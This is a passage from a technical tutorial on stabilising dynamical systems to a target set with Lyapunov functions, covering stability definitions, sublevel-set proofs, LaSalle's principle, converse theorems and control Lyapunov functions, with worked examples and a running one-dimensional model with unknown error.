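# Stabilising a system to a target set with a Lyapunov function when the model is uncertain

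## What it means to stabilise a system to a target set

In control theory, stabilising a system to a target set means choosing inputs so that the system stays near the set if it starts near it, and converges to the set from anywhere in some surrounding region. The system can be anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, a car or an electrical grid. The subject dates back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended a thesis on the stability of motion in 1892. The standard proof of stability still uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that decreases along every trajectory outside the target. Engineers usually apply this proof to a model, a set of equations that only approximates the real system. When a learning algorithm has produced the model, the control rule or both, the main uncertainty is how much the model differs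 from the real system.

A pendulum on a rigid rod can rest in two positions. With a little friction, it settles at the bottom however it is released. In theory it can also balance exactly upright, but the slightest push topples it. Tan and Platzer (2020) use this example to introduce stability in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, since the bottom position is stable by itself and the top position needs active control to become stable.

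### State, policy, closed loop and model

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system now. For the pendulum it consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω. The action u is the input a controller may choose, such as a torque at the pivot. In discrete time a function f takes the present state and action to the next state, written x⁺:

x⁺ = f(x, u).

A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an action, u = π(x). Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), in which the starting state x₀ determines every later state x₁, x₂, ….

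In continuous time, f gives the rate of change instead of the next state, and the closed loop is x' = f(x, π(x)). The definitions below stay almost the same, but t ranges over all times t ≥ 0 instead of whole steps, and the solution must exist for all time. For example, the solution of x' = x² starting at 1 fails this requirement because it goes to infinity as t approaches 1. In discrete time, the solution exists at every step as long as f always returns a state.

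Near the upright position, a good approximation of the pendulum is θ' = ω, ω' = aθ − bω − u, where b is the friction and a is gravity divided by the length of the rod. The policy u = k₁θ + k₂ω turns the second equation into ω' = −(k₁ − a)θ − (b + k₂)ω, the equation of a damped spring. Tan and Platzer prove, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the upright position is then stable for every k₁ > a and k₂ > −b. The first condition depends on a, so an engineer who has the wrong length for the rod can pick a k₁ that stabilises the model but not the real pendulum.

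Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write this kind of ignorance into the dynamics. They split the real system into two parts,

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is a model that the engineer has, for instance from physics, and g is everything the model leaves out. The size of g at a given state and action is the model error: the distance between the next state that the model predicts and the one that really follows. In continuous time it is the distance between the two rates of change.

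### Staying near, and converging

Let A be the target set. Assume that A is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. The distance from a state x to A is the distance to the nearest point of A:

‖x‖_A = inf { ‖x − y‖ : y ∈ A }.

If A is the interval from −1 to 1, the state 3 is at distance 2 from A, and every state in A is at distance 0.

A is *forward invariant* if

x₀ ∈ A implies x_t ∈ A for all t ≥ 0.

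A trajectory that starts in the target set A never leaves it. In discrete time, this holds if the successor f(x, π(x)) of every x in A is also in A, because the same argument applies at each later step.

A is *stable* if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖_A < δ implies ‖x_t‖_A < ε for all t ≥ 0.

For every tolerance ε, however small, there must be a margin δ, usually smaller than ε, such that any trajectory starting within δ of the target set stays within ε of it at all later times. A pendulum hanging at rest, for example, will stay within any chosen angle of the bottom if the push is light enough.

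A *attracts* nearby states if

there is a ρ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖_A < ρ implies ‖x_t‖_A → 0 as t → ∞.

Trajectories that start close enough to the set either reach it or come arbitrarily close to it. This definition does not restrict how they behave before then.

A is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and also attracts nearby states. This is the property that "stabilising to A" refers to.

Stability implies forward invariance. A trajectory that starts in A starts at distance zero, which is below every δ, so it stays within every ε of A and its distance must remain zero. The converse is false. For example, the upright equilibrium of an uncontrolled pendulum is invariant but unstable. Another example is the circle r = 1 under the planar flow r' = (1 − r)², θ' = 1, which Shocklab's *Limit Cycles* gives as an example of a semi-stable cycle. The circle is invariant and trajectories that start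 inside it converge to it, but those that start outside move away, however close they start.

### Why neither half implies the other

It is tempting to think that a set which attracts everything must be stable. The following flow on a circle shows otherwise. Let a point have angle θ and speed

θ' = 1 − cos θ.

The speed is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else. Every other point therefore moves anticlockwise towards θ = 2π, which is the same point as θ = 0, so all states converge to the target {0}. But a point that starts just past 0 has to travel almost the whole circle first.

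The failure is easy to see from the equation's exact solution, cot(θ/2) = cot(θ₀/2) − t. The point passes the far side of the circle at time cot(θ₀/2), or roughly 2/θ₀. This takes about 200 units of time from a start at 0.01 radians and about 2,000 from 0.001. Starting closer delays the excursion but doesn't shrink it, so for a tolerance of, for example, one radian, no δ is small enough. Sampling the same flow once per unit of time gives a discrete-time system with the same defect.

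The example is standard in courses. Rosales (2020), in *Answers to P-Set # 04, 18.385j/2.036j*, sets it in the plane by adding r' = (1 − r²)r, which pulls every point other than the origin onto the unit circle. A state that starts just above the rest point then moves about 2 away, the circle's full diameter, before it returns. A practice sheet from the University of Utah proves that the rest point is not stable by showing that, for any δ, some state starting within δ of it later passes through the diametrically opposite point.

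A target can also be stable without attracting anything. In the system x⁺ = x, nothing moves, so any target is stable with δ = ε, but no state outside the target approaches it. Similarly, a pendulum without friction keeps swinging lightly forever after a light push from the bottom. In Tan and Platzer's proof, the friction term turns stability into asymptotic stability.

Some definitions in the literature include only half of this distinction. For stochastic systems, *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) requires the target to be forward invariant and trajectories to converge to it with probability 1, but does not require trajectories that start near the target to stay near it. Without randomness, the arc from −0.1 to 0 on the circle above meets both requirements: the flow carries points of the arc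 up to 0 and holds them there, and all other points eventually reach the arc. Yet a state just past 0 still travels almost all the way around the circle before it gets there. Similarly, a controller that meets this definition could send a car into the opposite carriageway before returning it to its lane.

If A is stable and a trajectory comes arbitrarily close to A, then the trajectory converges to A. For any tolerance ε, because A is stable, there is a δ such that a trajectory that comes within δ of A stays within ε from then on, and this trajectory does come within δ at some moment. Tan and Platzer derive this as a rule of their logic. It makes convergence easier to prove, because it is enough to show that the trajectory gets close, without also showing that it stays close.

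### One margin and one deadline

*Uniform* asymptotic stability asks for constants that do not depend on the individual trajectory. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, state it for closed sets. The first condition is stability as above, with one δ for the whole length of A. The second replaces plain attraction by

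there is a ρ > 0 such that for every ε > 0 there is a T with ‖x_t‖_A < ε for all t ≥ T, whenever ‖x₀‖_A < ρ.

All trajectories that start within ρ of the target must settle by the same time T. The circle flow fails this condition too. The time a trajectory from θ₀ takes to go round the circle and return grows like 2/θ₀ as θ₀ approaches the target, so no single T works for all of them.

If A is compact (closed and bounded) and the closed loop is continuous, asymptotic stability implies uniform asymptotic stability. Each trajectory that starts in a small closed band around A comes within δ of A at some time, and by continuity, so do all trajectories from a neighbourhood of that starting point at the same time. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the band, so T can be the largest of the corresponding times.

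When a target is unbounded, convergence from some neighbourhood of it does not guarantee convergence from a band of fixed width around it. Consider a state (x, y) with x⁺ = x and y⁺ = (1 + x²)y², and let the target be the line y = 0. The state converges to the line exactly when the initial |y| is below 1/(1 + x²). This limit is 1 at x = 0, less than 0.01 at x = 10, and tends to zero as |x| grows. Every point of the line therefore has a neighbourhood that converges, although no band of fixed width does. El-Hawwary and Maggiore (2009), in *Reduction Principles and the Stabilization of Closed Sets for Passive Systems*, use a neighbourhood definition that would accept this line. They note that it is equivalent to the fixed-margin definition for compact sets but weaker for unbounded ones. *Reduction Theorems for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) notes that other authors prefer the stronger uniform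 notions for unbounded sets because Lyapunov functions then characterise asymptotic stability. Most targets in work on learned policies are compact, so the choice of definition makes no difference for them.

### Region of attraction

Asymptotic stability promises convergence from *some* neighbourhood of the target and is silent on its size. The *region of attraction* is the full set of starting states that converge:

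R(A) = { x₀ : ‖x_t‖_A → 0 as t → ∞ }.

For x⁺ = x³ and the target {0}, the region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1. A state that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.73, 0.39 and then 0.06, while one that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.33, 2.36 and then 13. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for any forward invariant set of states that converge to the target. That usage is common in papers that compute a region of attraction, because a proof usually covers only part of the full region.

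If the region is the whole state space, the stability is global. Global stability is often impossible. For example, a pendulum with friction that starts at rest exactly upright stays there, so the bottom position can be at most *almost* globally attractive, meaning that it attracts all starting states outside a negligible set. *Global phase and magnitude synchronization of coupled oscillators* (2017) proves a result of this kind for power inverters that must synchronize on a grid.

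A region of attraction also depends on the equations used, so a model can have a much larger one than the machine it describes. Engineers replace sin θ with θ when a pendulum is near the bottom, and Tan and Platzer prove that this simplified pendulum converges exponentially from every state. They note that the result does not hold for a real pendulum, which stays upright if it starts at rest there and nothing pushes it, whereas under the simplified equation it would come down.

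### Reaching, avoiding and stabilising

Stability is easy to confuse with two other properties. A system *reaches* a set if it is in the set at some time, and *avoids* a bad set if it is outside that set at all times. Verification researchers call avoidance safety, and call properties like reaching liveness. The system x⁺ = x + 1, started at 0, reaches the interval from 5 to 6 and then leaves it permanently. The system x⁺ = x, started at 3, stays at 3, so it avoids the state 10 but never gets closer to 0.

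A trajectory converges to a set if, for any chosen distance, it is within that distance of the set from some time on. This is a stronger condition than touching the set once, except that the trajectory need not ever reach the set. For example, a nonzero state that halves at each step converges to 0 but never arrives. Stabilising a system also does not guarantee that it avoids unsafe states. Stability limits excursions only for starts close to the target, so a car that begins far from its lane, but well inside the region of attraction, may cross a kerb on its way back. Tan and Platzer therefore require three things of an upright-pendulum controller: it must never command a dangerous torque, it must bring the pendulum up, and it must hold it there against small pushes.

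If the target set is forward invariant, a trajectory that enters it stays there, so stabilising the system to the set is nearly the same as reaching it. Lechner and colleagues use this to reduce convergence to reaching. Their argument requires the set to be forward invariant for the real system.

### Why the target is a set

Textbooks mostly treat stability about a single point, but a point is often the wrong target. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should be able to recover to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. Lechner and colleagues ask that a self-driving car return to its lane and stay there. Many combinations of position and velocity satisfy each of these aims.

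Sometimes the desired behaviour is a motion, as when a walking robot or an oscillator should repeat a cycle rather than settle at a point. The University of Rhode Island's *Limit Cycles* gives a simple example, r' = −αr(r − R), θ' = ω, with α and R positive. A small displacement from the circle of radius R decays like e^(−αRt), while the state keeps moving around the circle at the constant rate ω. The circle is asymptotically stable, but no single point on it is, because a trajectory that starts at a point moves away from it. Similarly, for a body spinning freely about one of its axes, the target is the line of pure rotations about that axis, at any speed.

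In other cases the designer wants to stabilise the system to a point but can't. A heater that is either on or off cannot hold a room at exactly 20 °C, but it can keep the temperature within a band. Zhou and colleagues use sets instead of points because they must approximate unknown dynamics, and they call stability about a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the intended point *practical stability*. Imprecise arithmetic can also make a set necessary, because the quantities a computer must compare near an equilibrium are so small that rounding errors exceed them. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a target with some interior, whereas other authors assume that a small neighbourhood is already stable or leave it unchecked. Tan and Platzer also treat ε-stability, which fixes a tiny ball around the point and requires only that trajectories starting near the point remain near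 the ball. They verify it for one jet-engine model with a radius of 10⁻¹⁰.

Stability of a set does not constrain how the state moves inside it, so a larger target guarantees less. The oscillator above meets the definition whether ω is large, small or negative, and a car that weaves from one edge of its lane to the other still satisfies "stay in the lane". At the extreme, the whole state space is asymptotically stable under any policy, because every state is at distance zero from it. Any requirement on the motion inside the set needs a separate proof. El-Hawwary and Maggiore give conditions for combining the two proofs when a smaller invariant set Γ lies inside a larger one O. They show that Γ is asymptotically stable if it is asymptotically stable for trajectories confined to O, and if O is itself stable and attracting near Γ. If Γ is unbounded, trajectories must also stay locally bounded.

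A set that contains a stable set is not necessarily stable. For example, the point 0 is asymptotically stable under x⁺ = −0.5x, but the interval [0, 1] is not even forward invariant, because 1 maps to −0.5. An engineer who replaces a target point with a larger set therefore has to check that the new set can itself be stabilised.

### A running example

One small system is enough to follow the rest of the argument. Its state x is a single number, and the real dynamics are

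x⁺ = 1.2x + u + d(x).

The engineer's model, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, omits a state-dependent term d(x) whose form the engineer does not know. In the notation of Berkenkamp and colleagues, h is 1.2x + u and g is d(x). The target is the point 0.

With no action the model predicts growth of 20 per cent per step, so a deviation doubles in about four steps. The policy is

u = −0.7x,

and the closed loop on the model becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. The policy halves the state at every step.

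The model satisfies all the definitions. The set {0} is forward invariant, since half of 0 is 0. It is stable with δ = ε, since no trajectory moves away from 0. It attracts every state, so the region of attraction is the whole line. The convergence is also uniform. For example, every trajectory that starts within 8 of the target is within 0.01 of it after ten steps, because 8/2¹⁰ is about 0.008.

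The machine's actual closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + d(x), not the model's x⁺ = 0.5x. If d(0) is not zero, the point 0 is not forward invariant, so the halving on the model does not by itself show that the real system is stabilised to 0.

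## The Lyapunov function as a certificate for a set

Checking the definition of stability directly requires knowing every trajectory of the closed loop for all time. This is easy for the model x⁺ = 0.5x, because the state after t steps is x₀/2ᵗ, but most systems have no such formula. With Lyapunov's method, the engineer instead checks a condition on single steps, which is that some function V of the state decreases at every step taken outside the target. According to Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, the method's strength is that it establishes stability without solving the equations, and its difficulty is finding V.

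### The conditions

Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the closed loop, so that x⁺ = F(x). Let A be a compact target set, and let D be a bounded region with A in its interior. A continuous function V, which gives every state a number, is a *Lyapunov function* for A on D if A is forward invariant and

V(x) = 0 for every x in A,

V(x) > 0 for every x in D outside A,

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x in D outside A.

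In continuous time the decrease condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0, where the left side is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. Zhou and colleagues state their theorem for a compact invariant set in this form. Invariance then follows from the other conditions, because a trajectory leaving A would have to raise V above zero while outside A, where V only falls. In discrete time the state can jump out of A in one step, so invariance needs a separate check. For example, let A be the interval from −1 to 1, and let F(x) = x/2 whenever |x| ≥ 1 but F(0) = 5. The distance to A falls at every state outside A, but the state 0 moves to 5, which is outside A.

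The term "Lyapunov function" has a different meaning in constrained reinforcement learning. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses it for an upper bound on an expected cumulative cost. This bound certifies that a policy keeps the cost within a given limit, not that the system converges to a set.

### From one step to all time

For a number c > 0, the *sublevel set* Ω_c consists of all states x with V(x) ≤ c. We choose c so that Ω_c lies entirely inside D. Since V is continuous and D is bounded, Ω_c is compact.

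The sublevel set Ω_c is forward invariant. A state x in Ω_c is also in D, where V does not increase from one step to the next, so V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) ≤ c and the next state F(x) is also in Ω_c. The same argument applies at every later step, and to every sublevel set Ω_b with b < c.

We prove stability by fitting a small sublevel set around the target. Let ε > 0 be any tolerance. The part of Ω_c at distance ε or more from A is compact and V is positive on it, so V has a smallest value m > 0 there. (If this part is empty, let m = c.) Let b be positive and smaller than both m and c, so that every state in Ω_b is within ε of A. Because V is continuous and is zero on the compact set A, there is a δ > 0 such that V(x) ≤ b whenever ‖x‖_A < δ. A trajectory that starts within δ of the target therefore starts in Ω_b, stays there, and so remains within ε of the target.

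To prove convergence, take any trajectory that starts in Ω_c. The value V(x_t) never increases and is never negative, so it converges to some limit ℓ ≥ 0. Suppose ℓ > 0. Then the trajectory stays in the set K of states with ℓ ≤ V(x) ≤ c, which is compact and does not meet A. If F is continuous, the decrease V(x) − V(F(x)) is continuous and positive on K, so it has a minimum γ > 0 there. V would then fall by at least γ at every step and be below ℓ after more than (c − ℓ)/γ steps, which is impossible. Hence ℓ = 0, and since small sublevel sets lie close to A, the distance to A also tends to zero.

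The target is therefore asymptotically stable, and all of Ω_c belongs to its region of attraction. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018), which collects the discrete-time theorems with proofs, gives the same kind of proof when the target is a single point.

### Why the sublevel set must fit inside the checked region

The invariance argument uses the decrease condition at every state of Ω_c, so it fails if part of Ω_c lies outside D. Take a planar system that turns the state by a quarter circle and shrinks it by a tenth,

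(x, y)⁺ = (−0.9y, 0.9x),

and let V = x² + y². Suppose an engineer has checked the decrease on the rectangle with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 2. The state (0, 2) is in the rectangle, and its successor (−1.8, 0) is not. V has fallen from 4 to 3.24, exactly as the condition requires, but the system is now at a state that nobody has checked, where its equations may be different and it may diverge. The largest sublevel set inside the rectangle is the disc of radius 1, and only that disc has a certificate.

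Restricting the sublevel set to D does not guarantee that trajectories stay in it. Zhou and colleagues define their sublevel sets as subsets of D and state that each is a region of attraction for any c > 0. When c is large enough, the set is all of D, and a trajectory that spirals inwards can still leave D, as the one from (0, 2) does. Their statement is correct for sublevel sets that are compact and lie in the interior of D.

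In discrete time, a trajectory can leave the part of a sublevel set inside a ball even if V decreases at every step. A continuous-time trajectory would have to cross the surface of the ball, where V is too large, but a discrete step can jump over the surface to a place where V is small again. Bof and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the decrease alone that trajectories stay inside. Their theorem still holds, because F is continuous and maps the target point to itself, so a state close enough to the target cannot jump that far. However, this argument only covers some small neighbourhood. For a region of a definite size, one has to know that V exceeds c everywhere outside D.

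### The certificate for the running example

For the model x⁺ = 0.5x and the target {0}, let V(x) = |x|. V is zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, and

V(0.5x) − V(x) = 0.5|x| − |x| = −0.5|x|,

which is negative at every state except 0. The sublevel set Ω_c is the interval from −c to c. The conditions hold on the whole line, so D can be any bounded interval around 0 and c can be as large as one likes.

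The *decrease margin*, the amount by which V falls in a step, is 0.5|x|. It is 4 at x = 8 and 0.005 at x = 0.01. V falls by the same factor at every state, since V(F(x)) = 0.5V(x). *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) requires this kind of geometric decrease in its discrete-time Lyapunov condition, with a factor ρ in place of 0.5.

### What each condition on V prevents

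If V can be zero away from the target, it can fall while the state moves away from the target in a direction that V doesn't measure. For example, in the system x⁺ = 0.5x, y⁺ = 2y with the origin as its target, V = |x| falls whenever x is not zero, even though y doubles at every step.

Continuity of V matters even when V is positive and falls everywhere off the target. For example, the circular flow θ' = 1 − cos θ attracts every state to θ = 0 without making that point stable. Let V(θ) = 2π − θ for 0 < θ < 2π, and let V(0) = 0. V is the angle still to travel, so off the target it is positive and falls along every trajectory. But V is almost 2π just past the target, so a small sublevel set never contains all the states within δ of the target, however small δ is. Lyapunov's own theorem on convergence excludes this case by requiring that V admit "an infinitely small upper limit", in the wording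 that Kellett reproduces, meaning that V must be small close to the target.

### A map for which strict decrease is not enough

Continuity of F entered the proof only once, where the decrease had to have a positive minimum on K. The following map on the states x ≥ 0 shows that this step can fail:

F(x) = x/2 for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

F(x) = (1 + x)/2 for x > 1.

Let the target be 0 and let V(x) = x. V is continuous and positive away from the target, and its sublevel sets are the compact intervals [0, c]. V falls by x/2 in one step when x is between 0 and 1, and by (x − 1)/2 when x is above 1. So V falls at every positive state.

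A trajectory from 3 nevertheless goes through 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and converges to 1. Each step halves the distance to 1, so the state never reaches it. The limit is ℓ = 1. On K, the decrease in V approaches zero as the state approaches 1 from above, but equals 0.5 at 1 itself. The decrease therefore has no positive minimum on K, so no fixed number of steps guarantees that V falls below 1.

The example depends on the jump in F at 1. If F were continuous, the successors of a trajectory converging to 1 would converge to F(1). These successors are the same trajectory one step later, so F(1) would equal 1 and V could not decrease there. In the example, the trajectory converges to 1, but a system starting at 1 would move to F(1) = 0.5.

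Here the target still attracts every state up to 1, but with more jumps in F it can attract no positive state at all. For each integer k, let F move every state in (2⁻ᵏ, 2⁻ᵏ⁺¹] half of the way to 2⁻ᵏ. V = x again falls at every positive state. But a trajectory that starts in one of these intervals always stays above 2⁻ᵏ, however close to 0 it starts, so the target is stable but not asymptotically stable.

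Either of two additions repairs the theorem. One is to require F to be continuous, which holds when the dynamics and the policy both are. The other is a *uniform margin*: for every b > 0 there must be a γ > 0 such that

V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) − γ whenever b ≤ V(x) ≤ c.

This inequality provides the γ that previously came from continuity, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The geometric condition V(F(x)) ≤ ρV(x) with ρ < 1 is enough, since it gives γ = (1 − ρ)b. The map above fails this condition because V(F(x))/V(x) tends to 1 as x decreases to 1. A policy that switches between actions at a threshold can create the same kind of jump, so checking only that V(F(x)) < V(x) does not establish convergence for such a policy.

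### Unbounded targets

The proof used compactness of A to find δ, and compactness of Ω_c to find m and γ. If the target is unbounded, such as a line, neither set is compact. Such targets arise in practice. Skjetne (2004) lists time-varying systems, manoeuvring and adaptive systems among the uses of set stability. If the dynamics depend on time, one can add time to the state as an extra variable, and the target "the position is zero" then becomes a line along the time axis.

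Let the target be the line y = 0 in the plane, and consider

x⁺ = x + 1, y⁺ = 2y, with V = |y|e⁻ˣ.

V is continuous and is zero exactly on the line. At every step it falls by about 26 per cent, since 2/e is about 0.74, but the distance to the line doubles. V falls only because x grows, and it can be arbitrarily small at any given distance from the line. A lower bound on V in terms of the distance rules this out.

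An upper bound is needed as well. Take

x⁺ = 0, y⁺ = (1 + x²)y/2, with V = (1 + x²)|y|.

V is now at least as large as the distance |y|, and it halves at every step, so every trajectory converges to the line. But a state with x = 100 first moves to about 5,000 times its initial distance from the line. This factor grows with x, so no single δ works along the whole line, and the target is not stable.

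The conditions that work for any closed forward invariant set are

α₁(‖x‖_A) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖_A),

V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖_A).

Here α₁ and α₂ are continuous, zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded, and α₃ is continuous, zero at zero and positive elsewhere. The bounds give δ explicitly as α₂⁻¹(α₁(ε)). If a trajectory starts within δ of the target, V starts below α₁(ε) and stays there, so the distance stays below ε. Because α₃ has a positive minimum on every closed band of distances that excludes zero, all trajectories that start within a given distance of the target settle by a common time, even if F is not continuous. The bounds add little when the target is compact and V is continuous. According to Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, when the target is a point, the two bounds together are equivalent to V being positive off the target and having compact sublevel sets.

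### When V sometimes stays level

Natural choices of V often fail the strict decrease condition. For a hanging pendulum with friction, θ' = ω and ω' = −a sin θ − bω, where θ is now the angle from the bottom. The energy V = ω²/2 + a(1 − cos θ) changes at the rate −bω², which is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily at rest, as at the top of each swing.

*LaSalle's invariance principle* covers such cases. Let Ω be a compact forward invariant set, let F be continuous, and suppose that V(F(x)) ≤ V(x) on Ω. Let E be the set of states x in Ω where V(F(x)) = V(x), and let M be the largest invariant set inside E, meaning that F(M) = M. Then every trajectory that starts in Ω converges to M. If M lies in the target, and V is zero on the target and positive elsewhere, the target is asymptotically stable, because the stability argument above does not require V to decrease strictly.

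The pendulum can stay in E only if it remains at rest, which is possible only where sin θ = 0, at the bottom or exactly upright. The upright position has energy 2a, so every trajectory that starts with energy below 2a converges to the bottom.

A discrete example is x⁺ = y, y⁺ = 0.5x with V = |x| + |y|. V falls by 0.5|x| at each step, so it stays level when x = 0. But a state (0, y) moves to (y, 0), which is outside E unless y = 0, so M contains only the origin. From (0, 4), the values of V are 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1. V halves over every two steps, so it also satisfies a multi-step decrease condition, which requires only that V fall within a fixed number of steps.

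The proof uses the trajectory's limit set, which consists of the points to which the trajectory keeps returning arbitrarily closely. Mei and Bullo (2017), in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, prove that for a continuous map and a bounded trajectory this set is nonempty, compact and invariant, and that the trajectory converges to it. V(x_t) approaches a number ℓ, so V equals ℓ everywhere on the limit set. Since the limit set is invariant, a step from any of its points leaves V at ℓ. The limit set therefore lies in E, and hence in M. Mei and Bullo wrote out these proofs because most textbooks treat only continuous time, and LaSalle's own book leaves the discrete-time lemmas as exercises.

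For the map with a jump at 1, the limit set of the trajectory from 3 is {1}, which is not invariant because F(1) = 0.5. *Spatially-distributed coverage optimization and control with limited-range interactions* extends the principle to maps that allow several successors, provided the map is closed. A map is closed if, whenever states x_k converge to x and their successors y_k converge to y, y is a successor of x. Closing the map above gives the state 1 two successors, 0.5 and 1. V does not change if 1 moves to 1, so the extended principle correctly includes 1 among the possible limits.

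LaSalle's principle guarantees convergence but doesn't give a rate. The decrease margin of the Lyapunov function is zero at some states outside the target, which leaves no room for model error at those states.

### Does a Lyapunov function always exist?

A theorem that derives a Lyapunov function from stability is a *converse theorem*. For linear systems x⁺ = Mx, with M a matrix, the answer is complete and can be computed. Choose any positive definite matrix Q, that is, a symmetric matrix with xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x. The origin is asymptotically stable if and only if the equation

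MᵀPM − P = −Q

has a positive definite solution P, and V = xᵀPx is then a Lyapunov function that falls by xᵀQx in each step. Bof and colleagues write the solution as the sum of (Mᵀ)ᵗQMᵗ over all t. In the running example M = 0.5. With Q = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, so P = 4/3 and V = 4x²/3 certifies the same model as |x|.

*A smooth converse Lyapunov theorem for robust stability* (Lin, Sontag and Wang, 1996) gives the standard result for sets and nonlinear systems in continuous time. If a closed invariant set is globally asymptotically stable, with constants that do not depend on the trajectory, then it has an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function V that satisfies the distance bounds and the decrease condition above. The set need not be compact, and the system may have bounded parameters that vary arbitrarily over time. If the set is stable for all such variations, one V decreases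 for every parameter value, so a single certificate can cover a whole family of systems.

The theorem gives neither a formula for V nor a method of finding it. A discrete-time converse theorem that Bof and colleagues prove shows why. Suppose that all trajectories near the origin satisfy ‖x_t‖ ≤ k‖x₀‖e^(−λt), and define V by adding up the squared distances along the first N states:

V(x₀) = ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_{N−1}‖².

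Moving one step along the trajectory drops the first term and adds ‖x_N‖², so V changes by ‖x_N‖² − ‖x₀‖². This change is at most −(1 − k²e^(−2λN))‖x₀‖², which is negative for large enough N. The construction works, but we can only show this if we already know that the trajectories decay, which is what the certificate was meant to prove.

Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's channel coding theorem, which proved that codes reaching a certain limit exist without constructing one. Converse theorems likewise guarantee that a stable system has a suitable V, so a designer has reason to search for one. A failed search is no evidence of instability, since the right V may lie outside the family of functions that the designer tried. Optimal control offers a general way to obtain V, as the minimum total cost of reaching the target. But Yegorov, Dower and Grüne (2019), in *Synthesis of control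 Lyapunov functions and stabilizing feedback strategies*, note that the usual grid methods for computing this minimum become extremely difficult in more than three dimensions, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the dimension.

### Choosing the action that makes V fall

So far the policy was fixed. A *control Lyapunov function* is a V for which, at every state outside the target, some available action makes V fall. Sanfelice (2013), in *Pointwise Minimum Norm Control Laws for Hybrid Systems*, defines it for a compact set. V must satisfy the distance bounds, and

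inf over u of V(f(x, u)) − V(x) ≤ −α₃(‖x‖_A).

Given such a V, a policy only has to pick a suitable action at each state. For the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u and V = |x|, every action strictly between −2.2x and −0.2x makes V fall when x is positive. For V to fall by at least half, the action must lie between −1.7x and −0.7x, inclusive. Sanfelice's policies choose the action of smallest magnitude that achieves the required decrease, which here is u = −0.7x, the policy of the running example.

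Sontag groups Lyapunov functions with the position scores of game-playing programs, the decreasing quantities used to prove that a program terminates, and the neural-network "critics" of learned control.

In continuous time, the central theorem is due to Zvi Artstein. It concerns systems in which the action enters linearly, x' = g₀(x) + u·g₁(x) in the case of one input. Such a system has a differentiable control Lyapunov function for the origin if and only if it has a stabilising policy that is locally Lipschitz everywhere except possibly at the origin, meaning that around each other state the policy changes at a bounded rate. Artstein's proof did not construct the policy. Sontag gives a formula. Let a = ∇V·g₀ be the rate at which V changes without any action, and let b = ∇V·g₁ be the effect of the action on that rate. Then take

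u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b if b ≠ 0, and u = 0 if b = 0.

With this action, V changes at the rate a + bu = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative. Where b = 0, the action has no effect on V, but a is negative because V is a control Lyapunov function. For x' = x + u and V = x²/2, the formula gives u = −(1 + √2)x, and the closed loop is x' = −√2x. The policy is also continuous at the origin if small actions are enough to make V fall at nearby states.

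Artstein's theorem does not carry over to systems in which the action enters nonlinearly. Sontag's example is

x' = x[(u − 1)² − (x − 1)][(u + 1)² + (x − 2)].

V = x² is a smooth control Lyapunov function, because at every nonzero x some action makes exactly one of the brackets negative. At x = 1 the action has to lie between −2 and 0, and at x = 2 between 0 and 2. A continuous policy must therefore pass through u = 0 at some x between 1 and 2. There the brackets equal 2 − x and x − 1, which are both positive, so the state moves away from the target. A policy with a single jump avoids this problem.

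Geometry can also force a policy to jump. In another of Sontag's examples, a dog must go left or right around an obstacle to reach a cat, and its choice has to switch somewhere. A shopping cart has the same problem even without an obstacle, because it cannot slide sideways. Roger Brockett proved that a continuous policy can stabilise a system to a point only if states and actions near that point can produce every sufficiently small velocity. A cart pointing roughly along the first axis cannot produce a velocity purely along the second, so no continuous policy can stabilise it to a chosen position and orientation, even though a person can easily push it there.

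The obstruction disappears if the policy can be discontinuous. Clarke, Ledyaev, Sontag and Subbotin proved that a stabilising policy exists exactly when, from every start, some sequence of actions brings the state to the target without a large detour. Their policy measures the state at short enough intervals and holds each action constant until the next measurement. Sontag proved that the same condition holds exactly when there is a continuous control Lyapunov function, which need not be differentiable everywhere.

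In discrete time, a discontinuous policy usually makes F discontinuous. Such a policy therefore needs a certificate with a uniform margin, and it can be fragile under small errors even when it has one for the model.

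## Learning a policy with its certificate and checking it on the model

A control Lyapunov function reduces stabilisation to finding V and proving that V decreases at every state of a region. Learning algorithms are good at finding V, but their output is only a *candidate* until someone completes the proof. We assume for now that the model is exact, so the next state is always f(x, π(x)).

### Where candidates come from

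The oldest candidate Lyapunov function is mechanical energy, which suits systems that lose energy through friction, such as a hanging pendulum. It works less well for an upright pendulum, because the potential energy is higher there than at any nearby position.

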